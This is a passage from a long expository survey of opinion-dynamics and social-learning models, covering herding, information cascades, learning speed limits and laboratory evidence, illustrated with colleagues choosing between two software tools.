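Suppose that colleague n, with belief xₙ, meets colleague k, with belief x_k. They both use tool 1 with probability xₙx_k, in which case n moves up by α(1 − xₙ). They both use tool 0 with probability (1 − xₙ)(1 − x_k), in which case n moves down by αxₙ. The expected change in n's belief is therefore

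α xₙ(1 − xₙ)(2x_k − 1).

On average, n's belief moves towards 1 if k leans towards tool 1 and towards 0 if k leans towards tool 0, rather than towards k's actual belief. If n is at 0.9 and k is at 0.6, n becomes more confident on average, even though k is less sure than n. Under the ordinary random-actions rule, n would become less confident. As a result, the average belief is no longer a martingale, and the formula for the odds of each herd no longer applies.

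Two colleagues who only meet each other can't stay divided under this rule unless they start out certain of opposite tools. Suppose one is close to 0 and the other close to 1. They will rarely use the same tool, and neither changes until they do. When they match, one of them moves a long way towards the other.

Larger groups can stay divided because each camp confirms its own views. Suppose that two colleagues have a belief of 0.01 in tool 1 and two have a belief of 0.99, with α = 0.5, and that a random pair meets in each round. When the first two meet, they almost always both use tool 0, which halves their belief in tool 1. The reverse happens in the other camp. A meeting between camps matters only if someone uses the tool they don't favour, which becomes less likely each time two members of the same camp meet. These shrinking chances add up to at most about a 16% chance that the two camps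 ever influence each other. In at least about 84% of runs, then, the camps become certain of opposite tools.

### Always taking the likelier action

In the physicist André Martins's original model of continuous opinions and discrete actions, agents always take the action they think is more likely to be right. Each agent treats its neighbours' actions as evidence. It multiplies its odds that action 1 is right by a fixed factor each time it sees a neighbour take action 1, and divides them by the same factor each time it sees a neighbour take action 0.

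Suppose that two departments of five people start with slight and opposite preferences. Each person's belief in tool 1 is 0.55 in one department and 0.45 in the other. Everyone sees the screens of the four other members of their own department and one member of the other. They treat each screen as a signal that is right 70% of the time, so each one changes the odds by a factor of 7/3. In the department that prefers tool 1, each person sees four screens for it and one against it. The one against cancels one of the four, and the remaining three multiply the odds in favor of tool 1 by (7/3)³, or about 12.7, in every round.

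After one round, these colleagues are 94% sure of tool 1. After three rounds, they are 99.96% sure of it, and the other department is equally sure of tool 0. No step in this process is random if everyone updates at once. Nobody has learned anything new since the first day, but the colleagues treat repeated sightings of the same habit as fresh evidence, much as Eyster and Rabin's naive followers count copies as independent opinions.

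As with the three agents earlier, the split lasts if people always take the likelier action, even if they average what they see instead of multiplying odds. With averaging, the two departments' beliefs would settle at 0.8 and 0.2, the shares of tool 1 on the screens they see. A split like this lasts as long as everyone gives more than half of their weight to people who take the same action as they do.

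If they chose at random instead, with the same weights and α = 0.1, the expected gap between the two departments would shrink by 4% per round and halve in about 17 rounds.

Real people probably fall in between, and even a small departure from choosing in exact proportion to belief matters in a large group. Abrahamsson and colleagues mention a related model in which agents act on a slightly exaggerated version of their belief. Suppose that people with a belief of 0.6 take action 1 62% of the time. With α = 0.1, this raises the average belief by 0.002 per round. In a fully connected group of a million, the random step is only about 0.00005, so the group almost certainly herds on the action it already prefers. In a group of ten, the random step is about 0.015, and luck still matters a great deal. The result that a large group herds at odds equal to its starting belief therefore holds only if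 people neither exaggerate nor play down their beliefs when they act.

### Saying one thing and believing another

Copying may also change what people say without changing what they think. In Jadbabaie, Makur and colleagues (2021), in *Inference in Opinion Dynamics under Social Pressure*, each agent has a fixed inner opinion, 0 or 1, and repeatedly declares an opinion in public. Its odds of telling the truth are roughly

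γ × (declarations heard that agree with its inner opinion ÷ declarations heard that contradict it).

The number γ measures honesty. If γ = 2, someone who has heard equally many declarations for each side tells the truth two-thirds of the time. All past declarations count equally, as in the Pólya urn.

Jadbabaie and colleagues solved the case where everyone hears everyone. When γ = 2 and 60% of the group privately hold opinion 1, members of this majority declare their true opinion 89% of the time in the long run, and members of the minority only 33% of the time. Opinion 1 therefore makes up 80% of declarations, although only 60% of the group hold it. More generally, when γ = 2, a private majority of size Φ appears to have size 3Φ − 1, which reaches 100% when Φ is two thirds. Above two thirds, members of the minority hide their opinion with a probability that approaches 1, although they never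 change their minds.

These long-run shares don't depend on chance, even though every declaration is random. Each person's honesty keeps pulling their declarations back towards their inner opinion, and this eventually outweighs any early luck. An ordinary Pólya urn has no such pull, so nothing corrects a lucky early run. A single agent with γ = 1 also lacks it and behaves exactly like the urn.

An observer can use the same formula to infer the share of people who hold an opinion from the share of declarations that favour it. If γ = 2 and 80% of declarations favour opinion 1, the true share is (0.8 + 1)/3, or 60%. If almost everyone declares opinion 1, the observer can conclude only that at least two thirds of the group believe it. The observer must know γ, which Jadbabaie and colleagues assume is the same for everyone. They also assume that inner opinions never change, so the model suits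 firm political loyalties better than a choice between two unfamiliar software tools.

Even a group whose members privately agree doesn't form a herd in the strict sense. Suppose everyone's inner opinion is 0 and γ = 2. The chance that a given person declares opinion 1 falls towards zero, but only about as fast as 1/√t. These chances add up to infinity over time, so someone will still occasionally declare 1, even though nobody holds that opinion.

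## Can new private evidence keep the group from going wrong?

In most of the models so far, each agent gets evidence only once, and copying and chance determine what happens next. Now suppose every colleague tries both tools again each day and gets a new private signal that is right 70% of the time. Anyone working alone would eventually become certain which tool is better, but a group whose members also watch one another may not, because copying can erode the effect of each person's own evidence as fast as it arrives.

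### Sharing whole beliefs

Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, added a stream of private signals to DeGroot averaging. Write Bₙ(t) for the belief that agent n reaches by starting from xₙ(t) and applying Bayes' rule to the latest signal. The agent then averages this with the neighbours' beliefs:

xₙ(t+1) = wₙₙ Bₙ(t) + Σₖ wₙₖ xₖ(t), summing over the neighbours k.

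Learning here means that every agent's belief in the truth converges to 1 with probability 1. This happens under four conditions:

- The network is strongly connected.
- Everyone gives some weight to their own evidence.
- At least one agent initially gives the truth some chance.
- For every false state of the world, at least one agent receives signals that can tell it apart from the truth.

In the office, one colleague with informative trials is enough, even if everyone else's trials are worthless and this colleague has little influence.

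The argument uses a score, the average of the logarithms of all agents' beliefs in the better tool, weighted by influence. Sharing beliefs never lowers this score, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. New evidence raises it on average as long as anyone mispredicts their own signals. But the score can't rise above zero, the logarithm of 1, so these gains must shrink to zero, and everyone must end up predicting their own signals correctly. A colleague with informative trials can do that only by becoming certain of the better tool. A weighted average of beliefs reaches 1 only if every belief in it does, so the people this colleague listens to must become certain too, as must the people they listen to, and so on through the whole network.

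The fourth condition lets people learn together what none of them could learn alone. In one example from the 2012 paper, seven agents in a ring face eight possible states, and all of them learn the truth even though each agent's signals can rule out only one of the seven false states. But the condition can fail even when the pooled signals would reveal the answer. Suppose two colleagues each see one coin toss a day, and the coins always match if tool 1 is better and always differ if tool 0 is. Comparing tosses would settle the question on the first day. But each coin on its own is fair in either case, so neither colleague's evidence ever moves their belief, and sharing beliefs teaches them nothing. Molavi and Jadbabaie, in *Aggregate Observational Distinguishability is Necessary and Sufficient for Social Learning*, showed that the group can't learn under this rule without the condition.

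The theorem doesn't establish how fast the group learns. Jadbabaie and colleagues note that the speed depends on the network and the signals, and that the group may learn more slowly than Bayesians would.

### Showing one action instead

Now suppose that colleagues see only each other's latest action, which each agent again draws at random according to their belief. The rule becomes

xₙ(t+1) = wₙₙ Bₙ(t) + Σₖ wₙₖ aₖ(t).

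If private signals are uninformative, the model is the same as the random-actions model. Even informative signals may not keep the group from going wrong forever. Salhab, Ajorlou and colleagues (2020) found in *Social Learning with Sparse Belief Samples* that if everyone trusts their neighbours more than their own evidence, there is a positive chance that they never learn the truth. The group can learn the truth if it includes confident experts who together can rule out every alternative, even if none of them can do so alone.

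A wrong herd can survive new private evidence because copying can shrink a small belief in the better option faster than the evidence increases it. Suppose tool 1 is better, but everyone is nearly certain of tool 0 and gives half the weight to their own evidence and half to their neighbours' choices. On most days nobody opens tool 1, so averaging in the neighbours' choices halves each colleague's small belief in it. Signals from their own trials that are right 70% of the time multiply a small belief by only about 1.4 per day in the long run, so the belief still shrinks by about 30% per day. If ten colleagues each have a belief of 0.001 in tool 1, there is at least a 91% chance that none of them ever opens it again, even though their trials keep favouring it.

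If the neighbours shared their whole beliefs, they would contribute 0.001 to the average instead of zero, and copying wouldn't shrink anyone's doubts. Actions still reflect beliefs accurately on average, but the group may never see the rare action that would correct the others. With these signals, a wrong herd can't last if everyone gives more than about 71% of their weight to their own evidence, because their trials then raise a small belief faster than copying shrinks it.

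### Keeping count

JafariNodeh, Ajorlou and Jadbabaie (2024), in *Belief Samples Are All You Need For Social Learning*, showed that agents who see only single actions can still learn if they use a different rule. Each agent keeps a private belief based only on their own signals, and separately counts how often each neighbour has taken each action. With two tools, the agent's odds on tool 1 are

(private odds)^wₙₙ × Πₖ (k's count for tool 1 ÷ k's count for tool 0)^wₙₖ.

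All counts start at 1 to avoid division by zero. The agent then draws an action from the resulting belief, as before. Every agent's belief in the true state converges to 1 with probability 1 if the network is strongly connected, every agent gives some weight to its own evidence, and the agents' signals together are enough to distinguish the states.

Suppose that tool 1 is better but everyone has used tool 0 for 20 days, and that each colleague gives half their weight to their own evidence and half to their neighbours' choices. The neighbours' counts give odds of 21 to 1 for tool 0, which the half weight reduces to their square root, about 4.6 to 1. In a typical run, 14 of a colleague's 20 trials favoured tool 1 and 6 favoured tool 0. These trials give odds of about 880 to 1 for tool 1, which the half weight reduces to about 30 to 1. The colleague's belief in tool 1 is therefore about 0.87,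 and the herd is very unlikely to last.

Private evidence eventually outweighs the neighbours' influence, because private odds grow exponentially with time while the ratio of counts grows at most linearly. Under the previous rule, the pressure to conform also grew exponentially, because each day of copying multiplied a small belief by the same fraction.

Keeping two records isn't enough if agents average them instead of multiplying their odds. Suppose one colleague has informative trials, the other has worthless ones, and each gives half their weight to their private belief and half to the share of days on which the other used tool 1. The informed colleague's private belief goes to 1, but the uninformed colleague's stays at 0.5, which keeps both of their combined beliefs below 1. The informed colleague settles at 5/6 and the uninformed one at 2/3. When agents multiply odds, a colleague with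 no evidence contributes odds of 1, which leave the result unchanged.

Even with multiplying, the uninformed colleague learns slowly. If the informed colleague uses tool 1 every day, the other's odds on it grow only as the square root of time, so the probability they assign to it reaches 99% after about 10,000 days. An informed agent's chance of taking the wrong action falls exponentially, so they take it only finitely many times. The uninformed colleague's chance falls so slowly that they will open the wrong tool infinitely often, though ever more rarely. The pair therefore learns the truth but never forms a herd in the strict sense.

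### A speed limit

Bayesians who receive new signals forever always learn the right answer eventually, so the open question for them is how long it takes. If the chance of choosing wrongly on day t falls roughly as e^(−rt), researchers call r the speed of learning. A colleague working alone with signals that are right 70% of the time has a speed of about 0.087, so their chance of error falls tenfold about every 26 days. A group of n colleagues who shared their signals would learn n times as fast.

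Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014), in *Rational Groupthink*, proved that a group whose members see only one another's actions has a maximum speed, however large it is. They assumed that everyone sees everyone's past actions and always takes the action that looks best that day. With 70% signals, no group can cut its errors tenfold faster than about every 7 days. With normally distributed signals, the limit is four times the speed of one person working alone. The argument also gives a lower limit for each group size:

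| Group size | Speed if they share signals | Highest possible speed if they see only actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.8 |

The speeds are multiples of the speed of one person working alone.

Suppose tool 1 is better, but by bad luck everyone opens tool 0 on the first few days. Each colleague's own trials soon favour tool 1. But each also reasons that anyone with strong evidence for tool 1 would have switched by now, and nobody has. This lack of switching is evidence for tool 0 that builds up every day, so a colleague needs ever stronger private evidence to switch. In a large group, the amount needed grows almost as fast as private evidence typically accumulates, so the wrong consensus can last a long time. Harel and colleagues call this "rational groupthink". If it lasts long enough, every member's own evidence almost certainly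 points strongly to the right action, yet they all rationally ignore it.

These speeds describe the distant future, when errors are already rare, but a group can waste most of its evidence from the start. Harel and colleagues also studied groups in which individual signals get weaker as the group grows, so that pooling one day's signals gives the right answer 84% of the time whatever the group's size. For any fixed number of days, everyone in a large enough group will almost certainly follow the first day's majority. That majority is right about 79% of the time, while pooling four days of signals would give the right answer about 98% of the time.

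*Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2021) extends the limit from groups where everyone sees everyone to every strongly connected network, and to patient agents who might take a worse action now to get more information from others later. With signals that are right 90% of the time, no such network learns more than ten times as fast as one person alone, so a group of 1,000 loses at least 99% of its information. Everyone in the network learns at the same speed, because anyone who fell behind could copy a neighbour. If that speed were too high, the actions people see would outweigh any private evidence they could have. People would then stop using their private evidence, and their actions would no longer carry the information needed to learn that fast.

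Harel and colleagues noted that agents in some earlier models pool information efficiently by following simple averaging rules, and they attributed the difference to rationality. But the agents in those models share their full beliefs. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, proved that when agents see only actions, there is a limit on how fast the slowest learner can learn, whatever rules the agents follow, even if a planner chose the rules to make everyone learn as fast as possible. The difference is therefore better explained by actions revealing less than beliefs do than by rationality. To be right nearly all the time, agents must take the same action on most days, but to inform others, their actions must depend on their private signals. Large groups can get arbitrarily close to Brandl's limit, so this conflict doesn't prevent people from learning faster together than alone.

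### New people instead of new trials

New evidence can also arrive with new people. In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2008) returned to the sequential model but let each person see only some of the earlier choices. Which choices a person sees may be random, and others don't know which ones that person saw. Learning now means that the nth person's chance of choosing correctly approaches 1 as n grows.

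The group can't learn if infinitely many people have a chance, one that doesn't shrink to zero, of seeing only choices from some fixed, finite set of early ones. Acemoglu and colleagues call the absence of this problem "expanding observations". Expanding observations guarantee learning when signals are unbounded, which is also Smith and Sørensen's condition for learning when everyone sees all earlier choices. Someone who sees a single earlier choice can always copy it, and does better by departing from it when their own signal is strong enough, so small improvements add up along the chain.

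Suppose the nth person sees each earlier choice independently with probability A/(n−1)^C, where A and C are positive constants. The group learns if C is below 1 and does not learn otherwise. At C = 1, people see A earlier choices on average, no matter how many people chose before them. With C = 1 and A = 3, about 5% of people see no earlier choices and have only their own signal to go on.

Learning can be extremely slow even when it is certain to happen eventually. *Lower Bounds on the Rate of Learning in Social Networks* (Lobel, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2009) compares people who see only the latest choice with people who see one earlier choice picked at random. It uses the signal s from the sequential example, with density 2s or 2(1−s). If the person observed is wrong with probability e, the observer is wrong with probability e − e². When people see the latest choice, the nth person's chance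 of error falls roughly as 1/n, reaching 10% with the sixth person and 1% with about the 94th. When they see a random earlier choice, it falls only as 1/log n, because people keep seeing the choices of early people who knew little. It then takes about 145 people to reach 10% and about 10⁴¹ to reach 1%.

With bounded signals, the group fails to learn in most common networks, including those where everyone sees all earlier choices, only one of them, or a fixed number picked at random. Acemoglu and colleagues found an exception in which the nth person sees nobody with probability 1/n and otherwise sees all earlier choices. The people who see nobody must follow their own signals, so their choices add independent evidence. They also become rare enough that their own errors stop mattering. Because the probabilities 1/n add up to infinity, the independent evidence grows without limit, and the group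 learns.

But the group learns very slowly. Only about 14 of the first million people see nobody else's choice. If signals are right 70% of the time, about 10 of those 14 will choose against the herd when it is wrong, and about 4 will when it is right. Later people have little other evidence of whether the herd is right.

Acemoglu and colleagues stress that the randomness is essential. If the people who saw nobody were instead those at prime-numbered places in the queue, the group would fail to learn by their definition, because those people would still be wrong 30% of the time. But the first million places include 78,498 primes, so everyone else would soon have far more independent evidence than in the random network and would almost always be right.

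With more than two possible states, even unbounded signals may not be enough to keep the group from going wrong. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* replaces the requirement of unbounded signals with a joint condition on people's preferences and the information available to them. Roughly, whenever knowing the true state would be useful, some signal must still be able to change what people do.

### One signal each, but many guesses

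People in a real network can also keep talking after their evidence has run out. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2018), in *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*, gave each agent a single signal and let everyone repeatedly announce their best guess to their neighbours. They proved that in any connected network where observation is mutual, everyone eventually settles on the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows. This holds even if signals are bounded, but they must vary continuously in strength so that exact ties don't occur.

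The proof uses the fact that in a very large network of this kind, distant regions reach their answers almost independently, because each relies mainly on local evidence. If the whole network still ends up agreeing, many nearly independent answers support its conclusion.

Observation in both directions matters because it stops a small group from influencing everyone while hearing from almost no one. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz give the example of a "royal family" of five people who watch one another and are watched by everyone else. Only one of the five watches anyone outside the family, a single member of the public, and that is enough to make the network strongly connected. If signals are right 70% of the time, all five royals start out wrong in about one in 400 cases. Everyone else then follows them, as outsiders follow the Senate in Mossel and Tamuz's example. The theorem doesn't give the number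 of rounds of guessing a large network needs.

Mossel, Mueller-Frank and colleagues (2018) proved in *Social Learning Equilibria* that, in a very large group with independent signals, a herd of rational agents is right at least as often as someone with the strongest possible signal would be. This minimum holds regardless of the order in which people act or who sees whom. If signals are right 70% of the time, the minimum is 70%. The sequential office exceeds it, at 84.5%, but the random-actions office falls short, at 58%.

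### Counting early evidence too often

These guarantees for Bayesians assume that people allow for copying. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2017) puts Eyster and Rabin's naive agents, who mistake copies for fresh evidence, on a network. Actions reveal exact beliefs, signals can be arbitrarily strong, and each newcomer brings new evidence. Yet the group learns the truth with certainty only if no single person's signal has a lasting influence on everyone's beliefs, and most of the common networks fail this condition.

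A person's influence depends on how many paths lead back to them from later people. Suppose each person adds their own log odds to those of everyone before them, multiplied by a link strength q. Each newcomer then multiplies the running total by 1 + q before adding new evidence, so the weight of early signals grows exponentially and later signals never match it. The first person's signal ends up with a share q/(1+q) of the total weight, and each later signal has 1/(1+q) times the weight of the one before.

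An average with these weights is only as accurate as an equally weighted average of (q+2)/q signals, however many people join. If signals are normally distributed and each is right 70% of the time, the chance that the group becomes certain of the wrong answer is as follows.

| Link strength q | First signal's share of the weight | Equivalent number of pooled signals | Chance of certainty in the wrong answer |
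|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 18.2% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5 | 12.0% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 9 | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 21 | 0.8% |

Denser networks therefore do worse, whereas under Acemoglu and colleagues' conditions for learning with unbounded signals, density makes no difference to the final outcome.

Separating the group into communities can also help, because each community double-counts less of the other's evidence. Dasaratha and He found that naive groups are more likely to go wrong as two communities become more integrated. But if actions only coarsely reflect beliefs, partly separated communities may disagree forever, even as their members see more and more people from the other community.

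### Links that keep changing

Real networks also change from day to day, but this may hinder learning surprisingly little when agents share whole beliefs and keep receiving evidence. *Social Learning under Randomized Collaborations* (2022) models agents who each listen to just one randomly chosen neighbour at a time. They still learn the truth with probability 1, and in the long run they learn as fast as agents who listen to all their neighbours every time.

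Without new evidence, changing links can make the outcome random even when agents tell each other their exact beliefs. Mudekereza (2025) studied DeGroot averaging with randomly varying weights in *Collective Intelligence in Dynamic Networks*. Suppose two colleagues each independently pick a new weight for the other's belief every day, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. They always reach a consensus, but each one's share of influence over it is random. A given colleague has about a 10% chance of ending up with more than 80% of the influence.

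This randomness fades in large groups. If 100 colleagues each split their weight across the group at random every day, with every possible split equally likely, each one's long-run influence averages 1% and typically varies by about 0.1 percentage points. In Mudekereza's model, a society learns if its consensus approaches the truth as the society grows. If people start with independent and unbiased estimates, this happens exactly when the expected influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero, much as in Golub and Jackson's fixed networks. Random changes tend to speed up agreement in sparse networks, where they create missing contacts, and to slow it in well-connected ones. In some networks they can cause lasting disagreement.

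## Do people herd like this in laboratory experiments?

Subjects in laboratory experiments do copy one another, and sometimes copy a mistake, but their cascades are far less stable than the standard theory predicts. Experimenters can test this because they hand out the private signals themselves, so they can compare every choice with the one that follows from Bayes' rule. Outside the laboratory, nobody can see what each person privately knew before copying someone else.

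### Cascades that form and break

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, had subjects guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters had chosen. Each subject heard all the earlier guesses and privately saw one ball from the urn, whose colour indicated the right urn two times in three. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made it rational to follow. But subjects went against the cascade more than 25% of the time when their ball contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time even when their ball agreed with it.

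Anderson and Holt's groups made only six guesses each, too few to show whether a cascade lasts. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, therefore ran the game with sequences of 20 and 40 students at Caltech and UCLA. Each urn held nine balls, of which five or six matched the urn's colour, depending on the session, so the colour of a single drawn ball matched the urn's 56% or 67% of the time. Students earned $1.00 for naming the right urn and $0.10 for the wrong one. They made 8,760 guesses in 322 sequences.

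In theory, nearly every sequence enters a cascade within six guesses and never leaves it. The table shows the share of the 40-guess sequences in which a cascade had started and nobody had yet broken it.

| Guesses so far | Signals right 56% of the time | Signals right 67% of the time | Standard theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36% | 53% | 98–99% |
| 10 | 14% | 42% | about 100% |
| 20 | 2% | 32% | about 100% |
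| 40 | 0% | 13% | about 100% |

The first cascade lasted to the end in only 25 of the 322 sequences across all sessions. With the weaker signals, a sequence of 40 guesses had seven or eight cascades on average, each lasting about two guesses.

Cascades were much more durable when signals were more accurate. In one extra session with signals that were right 75% of the time, 28 of 30 sequences kept an unbroken cascade through all 20 guesses, compared with 12 of 90 when signals were right 67% of the time. The office example uses 70% signals, which fall between these two values, so we can't tell from these results whether its cascades would usually last or usually break.

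In 84% of cases, the student who broke a cascade held a ball that contradicted it, so a break was informative. After a break, a cascade on the wrong urn was followed by one on the right urn about 21% of the time, while a cascade on the right urn was followed by one on the wrong urn less than 6% of the time. The cascades were "self-correcting" only in the sense that they drifted slowly towards the truth, since about four in five broken wrong cascades re-formed on the same wrong urn.

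Goeree and colleagues explain the breaks with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people make mistakes but make costly mistakes less often. Someone with belief x takes action 1 with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(λ(1 − 2x))).

The number λ measures how closely choices follow beliefs. People choose at random when λ is 0 and almost always take the action they believe is more likely to be right when it is very large. In the model, everyone also knows that others make mistakes and allows for this.

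This change reverses the main prediction of the cascade model. A person with a contrary signal is always more likely to break a run than a person with a confirming one, so every choice reveals a little about that person's signal. Strictly speaking, cascades never form, and the public belief converges to the truth with probability 1 even though signals are bounded. Occasional breaks have the same effect as the rare, very strong signals in Smith and Sørensen's model.

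The model fits the data well once it also allows people to overweight their own signals. For the sequences of 40 with weaker signals, it predicts 7.3 cascades per sequence, and the students produced 7.5. Goeree and colleagues estimated the model's parameters from the same experiment, so this match is weaker evidence than it seems. Forty guesses can't show that a group always reaches the truth, but students whose own ball was misleading did guess right more often later in a sequence, as we would expect if information keeps accumulating.

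### How much people trust their own signal

When the evidence was balanced, the students followed their own ball 85% of the time, rather than the 50% expected from a fair coin toss. If people in the office did the same, and otherwise behaved as in the standard model, the chance of a wrong cascade would be about 19%, between the 15.5% for colleagues who always follow their own signal when the evidence is balanced and the 24.7% for those who toss a coin.

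The students overweighted their own evidence in other situations too. Goeree and colleagues estimated that they treated one private signal as if it were about 2.5 signals. Suppose everyone in the office did the same but made no other mistakes. Two colleagues have opened tool 1, which gives odds of 5.4 to 1 in its favour, and the third has a signal for tool 0. The third colleague counts that signal 2.5 times, which gives odds of about 8 to 1 for tool 0, and so opens tool 0. A cascade now starts only when one tool leads by three. This takes 6.4 choices on average instead of 3.4, but the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 15.5% to 7.3%. Following their own signal makes the third colleague wrong 70% of the time in this situation, but it helps everyone who chooses later.

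*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 cascade experiments to measure how strong contrary evidence must be before people give up their own signal. Weizsäcker estimated the odds that a player's signal was wrong from how often it turned out to be wrong in each situation. A player who wants to be right should abandon the signal once those odds exceed 1 to 1, but the average player did so only when they exceeded 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, players still went with their own signal most of the time.

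The threshold of 2 to 1 applies to all the evidence together, including the player's own signal. A colleague with a 70% signal for tool 0 should switch to tool 1 once the other evidence for it exceeds 2.3 to 1. With Weizsäcker's threshold, they would wait until it exceeded 4.7 to 1. Two earlier choices of tool 1 are just enough to make them switch if colleagues follow their own signals when the evidence is evenly balanced. If colleagues toss a coin instead, the two choices provide odds of only about 3 to 1, which is not enough.

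The size of this bias is in dispute. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pointed out that Weizsäcker estimated the accuracy of the signals from each experiment's results, although the experimenters had told the players the true accuracy. In small samples, the estimate can differ a lot from the true figure. In four treatments, the estimates implied that some first players, who had seen only their own signal, would have done better to contradict it. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also applied Weizsäcker's method to simulated players who judged the odds correctly but made some mistakes, and the method made these players look biased towards their own signals.

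They repeated the analysis with the true accuracies and a slightly different data set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people:

| | Weizsäcker's method | True accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that own signal is wrong at which half of players abandon it | 68% | 61% |
| Share of correct choices when following others is better | 44% | 60% |

The correction doesn't remove the bias. Players followed their own signal 92% of the time when they should have, much more often than they followed others when that was the better choice. But the mistakes cost players less than this difference suggests, because many happened when the two options were almost equally good. Players earned 87% of the best possible amount when they should have followed others and 93% when they should have followed their own signal.

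Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also cite their own experiment with almost 20,000 decisions in a single cascade game, in which the bias nearly disappeared. People who face many similar decisions may therefore learn to give others' choices roughly the right weight, but few people choose software that often.

Other experiments do find that people give too much weight to their own evidence. Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber (2016) found this by estimating the weight that people gave to each kind of evidence in a cascade experiment. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites a finding from 2022 that people do this only when their signal conflicts with what others have done. If that is right, a fixed multiplier such as 2.5 is a useful summary but not a good description of how people think, because it implies that they would also be overconfident when their signal agrees with what others have done.

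Professional experience doesn't always prevent herding either. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes experiments with financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade, who followed others' wrong choices instead of their own signals.

### Groups that guess repeatedly

In cascade experiments, each person guesses once per round. In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) let people guess repeatedly, like colleagues who see one another's screens every day. They ran 95 sessions with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 50 sessions with 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City.

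In each session, the experimenters placed seven people on a network and gave each of them one signal, which was right five times in seven. All seven then guessed at the same time, saw their neighbours' guesses and guessed again, for about six rounds on average. Everyone had a map of the whole network and a record of their neighbours' earlier guesses, so nobody had to rely on memory. The experimenters paid villagers 100 rupees for a correct guess in one randomly chosen round, plus 20 rupees for taking part, which together came to just under a day's wage.

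Chandrasekhar and colleagues compared Bayesians with people who adopt the majority guess among themselves and their neighbours. This majority rule is a version of DeGroot averaging for people who see only yes-or-no guesses, and it can leave small groups stuck on one choice. Suppose three coworkers all watch one another and each also watches one outsider. If all three choose tool 0, each sees at least three people choosing tool 0, counting themselves, and at most one choosing tool 1, so none of them will ever change, whatever the rest of the office does. Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a set of people with more links to one another than to outsiders a "clan".

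Some clans agreed on the wrong answer in cases where Bayesians would later have changed their minds. Among the villagers, 94.6% of these clans kept that answer, compared with 30.3% among the students, though the students' figure comes from only 33 cases.

Another test used situations in which a person had seen enough to work out which answer most of the seven signals supported. A Bayesian in that position should never change their guess again. When following the majority rule meant changing their guess, villagers did so 94.5% of the time and students 60%.

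A test of copying is harder to interpret. If one neighbour sees everything you see and more, copying that neighbour may be best, but villagers failed to do so 82.9% of the time and students 54.5%. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024), in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, showed that Bayesians should imitate a neighbour only under a stricter condition than the original theorem stated, so some of the apparent failures may have been sensible.

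Taking the games as a whole, Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian. These estimates are rough, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points, so the students' true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. The model also includes only two rules, with an allowance for mistakes. About 13% of second-round guesses at both sites broke both rules, yet the Bayesians in the model don't expect anyone to make mistakes. Chandrasekhar and colleagues calculated that a model with Bayesians who did expect mistakes would take about 377 million years to compute for seven people.

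Clans are probably common outside the laboratory. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated the majority rule on the networks of 75 real Indian villages, with signals that were right 60% of the time. On average, 20% to 25% of households got stuck, and in one village more than 45% did. This suggests that villages would split into local pockets rather than form a single herd. The random-actions model predicts that such pockets eventually dissolve, but a six-round game is too short to test this.

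### Counting copies as evidence

If people treat copied choices as independent evidence, denser networks should make them less accurate. Dasaratha and He (2019) tested this prediction in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* with 1,040 online workers, who guessed one after another in groups of 40. Each person had a 25% chance of seeing each earlier guess in sparse networks and a 75% chance in dense ones. Private signals varied in strength, and a person who used only their own signal could be right 69.2% of the time.

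Dasaratha and He decided in advance to judge each network by the accuracy of its last eight people:

| | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Prediction if everyone treats guesses as independent | about 88% | 77.7% |
| Prediction if everyone is Bayesian | no exact figure | at least 96.8% |

Seeing others' guesses improved accuracy by 8.7 percentage points in sparse networks but by only 4.1 points in dense ones. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if density had no effect. Bayesians would guess almost perfectly in dense networks, so they couldn't do much better in sparse ones.

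People in sparse and dense networks were about equally willing to follow others. The last eight people went against their own signals in 138 of 1,040 guesses in sparse networks and 136 of 1,040 in dense ones. When they did, they were right 82% of the time in sparse networks and 71% in dense ones. The dense networks also produced more extreme results in both directions, as we would expect if some groups herded on the right answer and others on the wrong one.

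In a follow-up experiment with 624 people, the first 32 in each group saw nobody else's guess, and later participants saw only guesses by these 32. There were no copied guesses to double-count, and accuracy was higher in dense networks (72.5%) than in sparse ones (68.2%). This reversal is good evidence that copied guesses had made dense networks less accurate in the first experiment, although Dasaratha and He ran the follow-up three years later and its subjects made more mistakes.

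The follow-up also shows how much people lose by underusing independent evidence. Each person in the dense networks saw about 24 independent guesses. The error rate of the first 32 people implies that such guesses were right roughly 62% of the time. If so, a person who followed the majority would have been right about 88% of the time. The subjects were right about 15 percentage points less often than that, even though the guesses they saw weren't copied.

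The same person can trust others too little early in a run and too much later, when they count copies as evidence. Suppose a colleague counts their own signal as 2.5 signals and each screen they see as one. With two screens against them, they stick with their own tool when they should switch. With ten screens against them, they count ten signals, although perhaps only the first three choices revealed anything.

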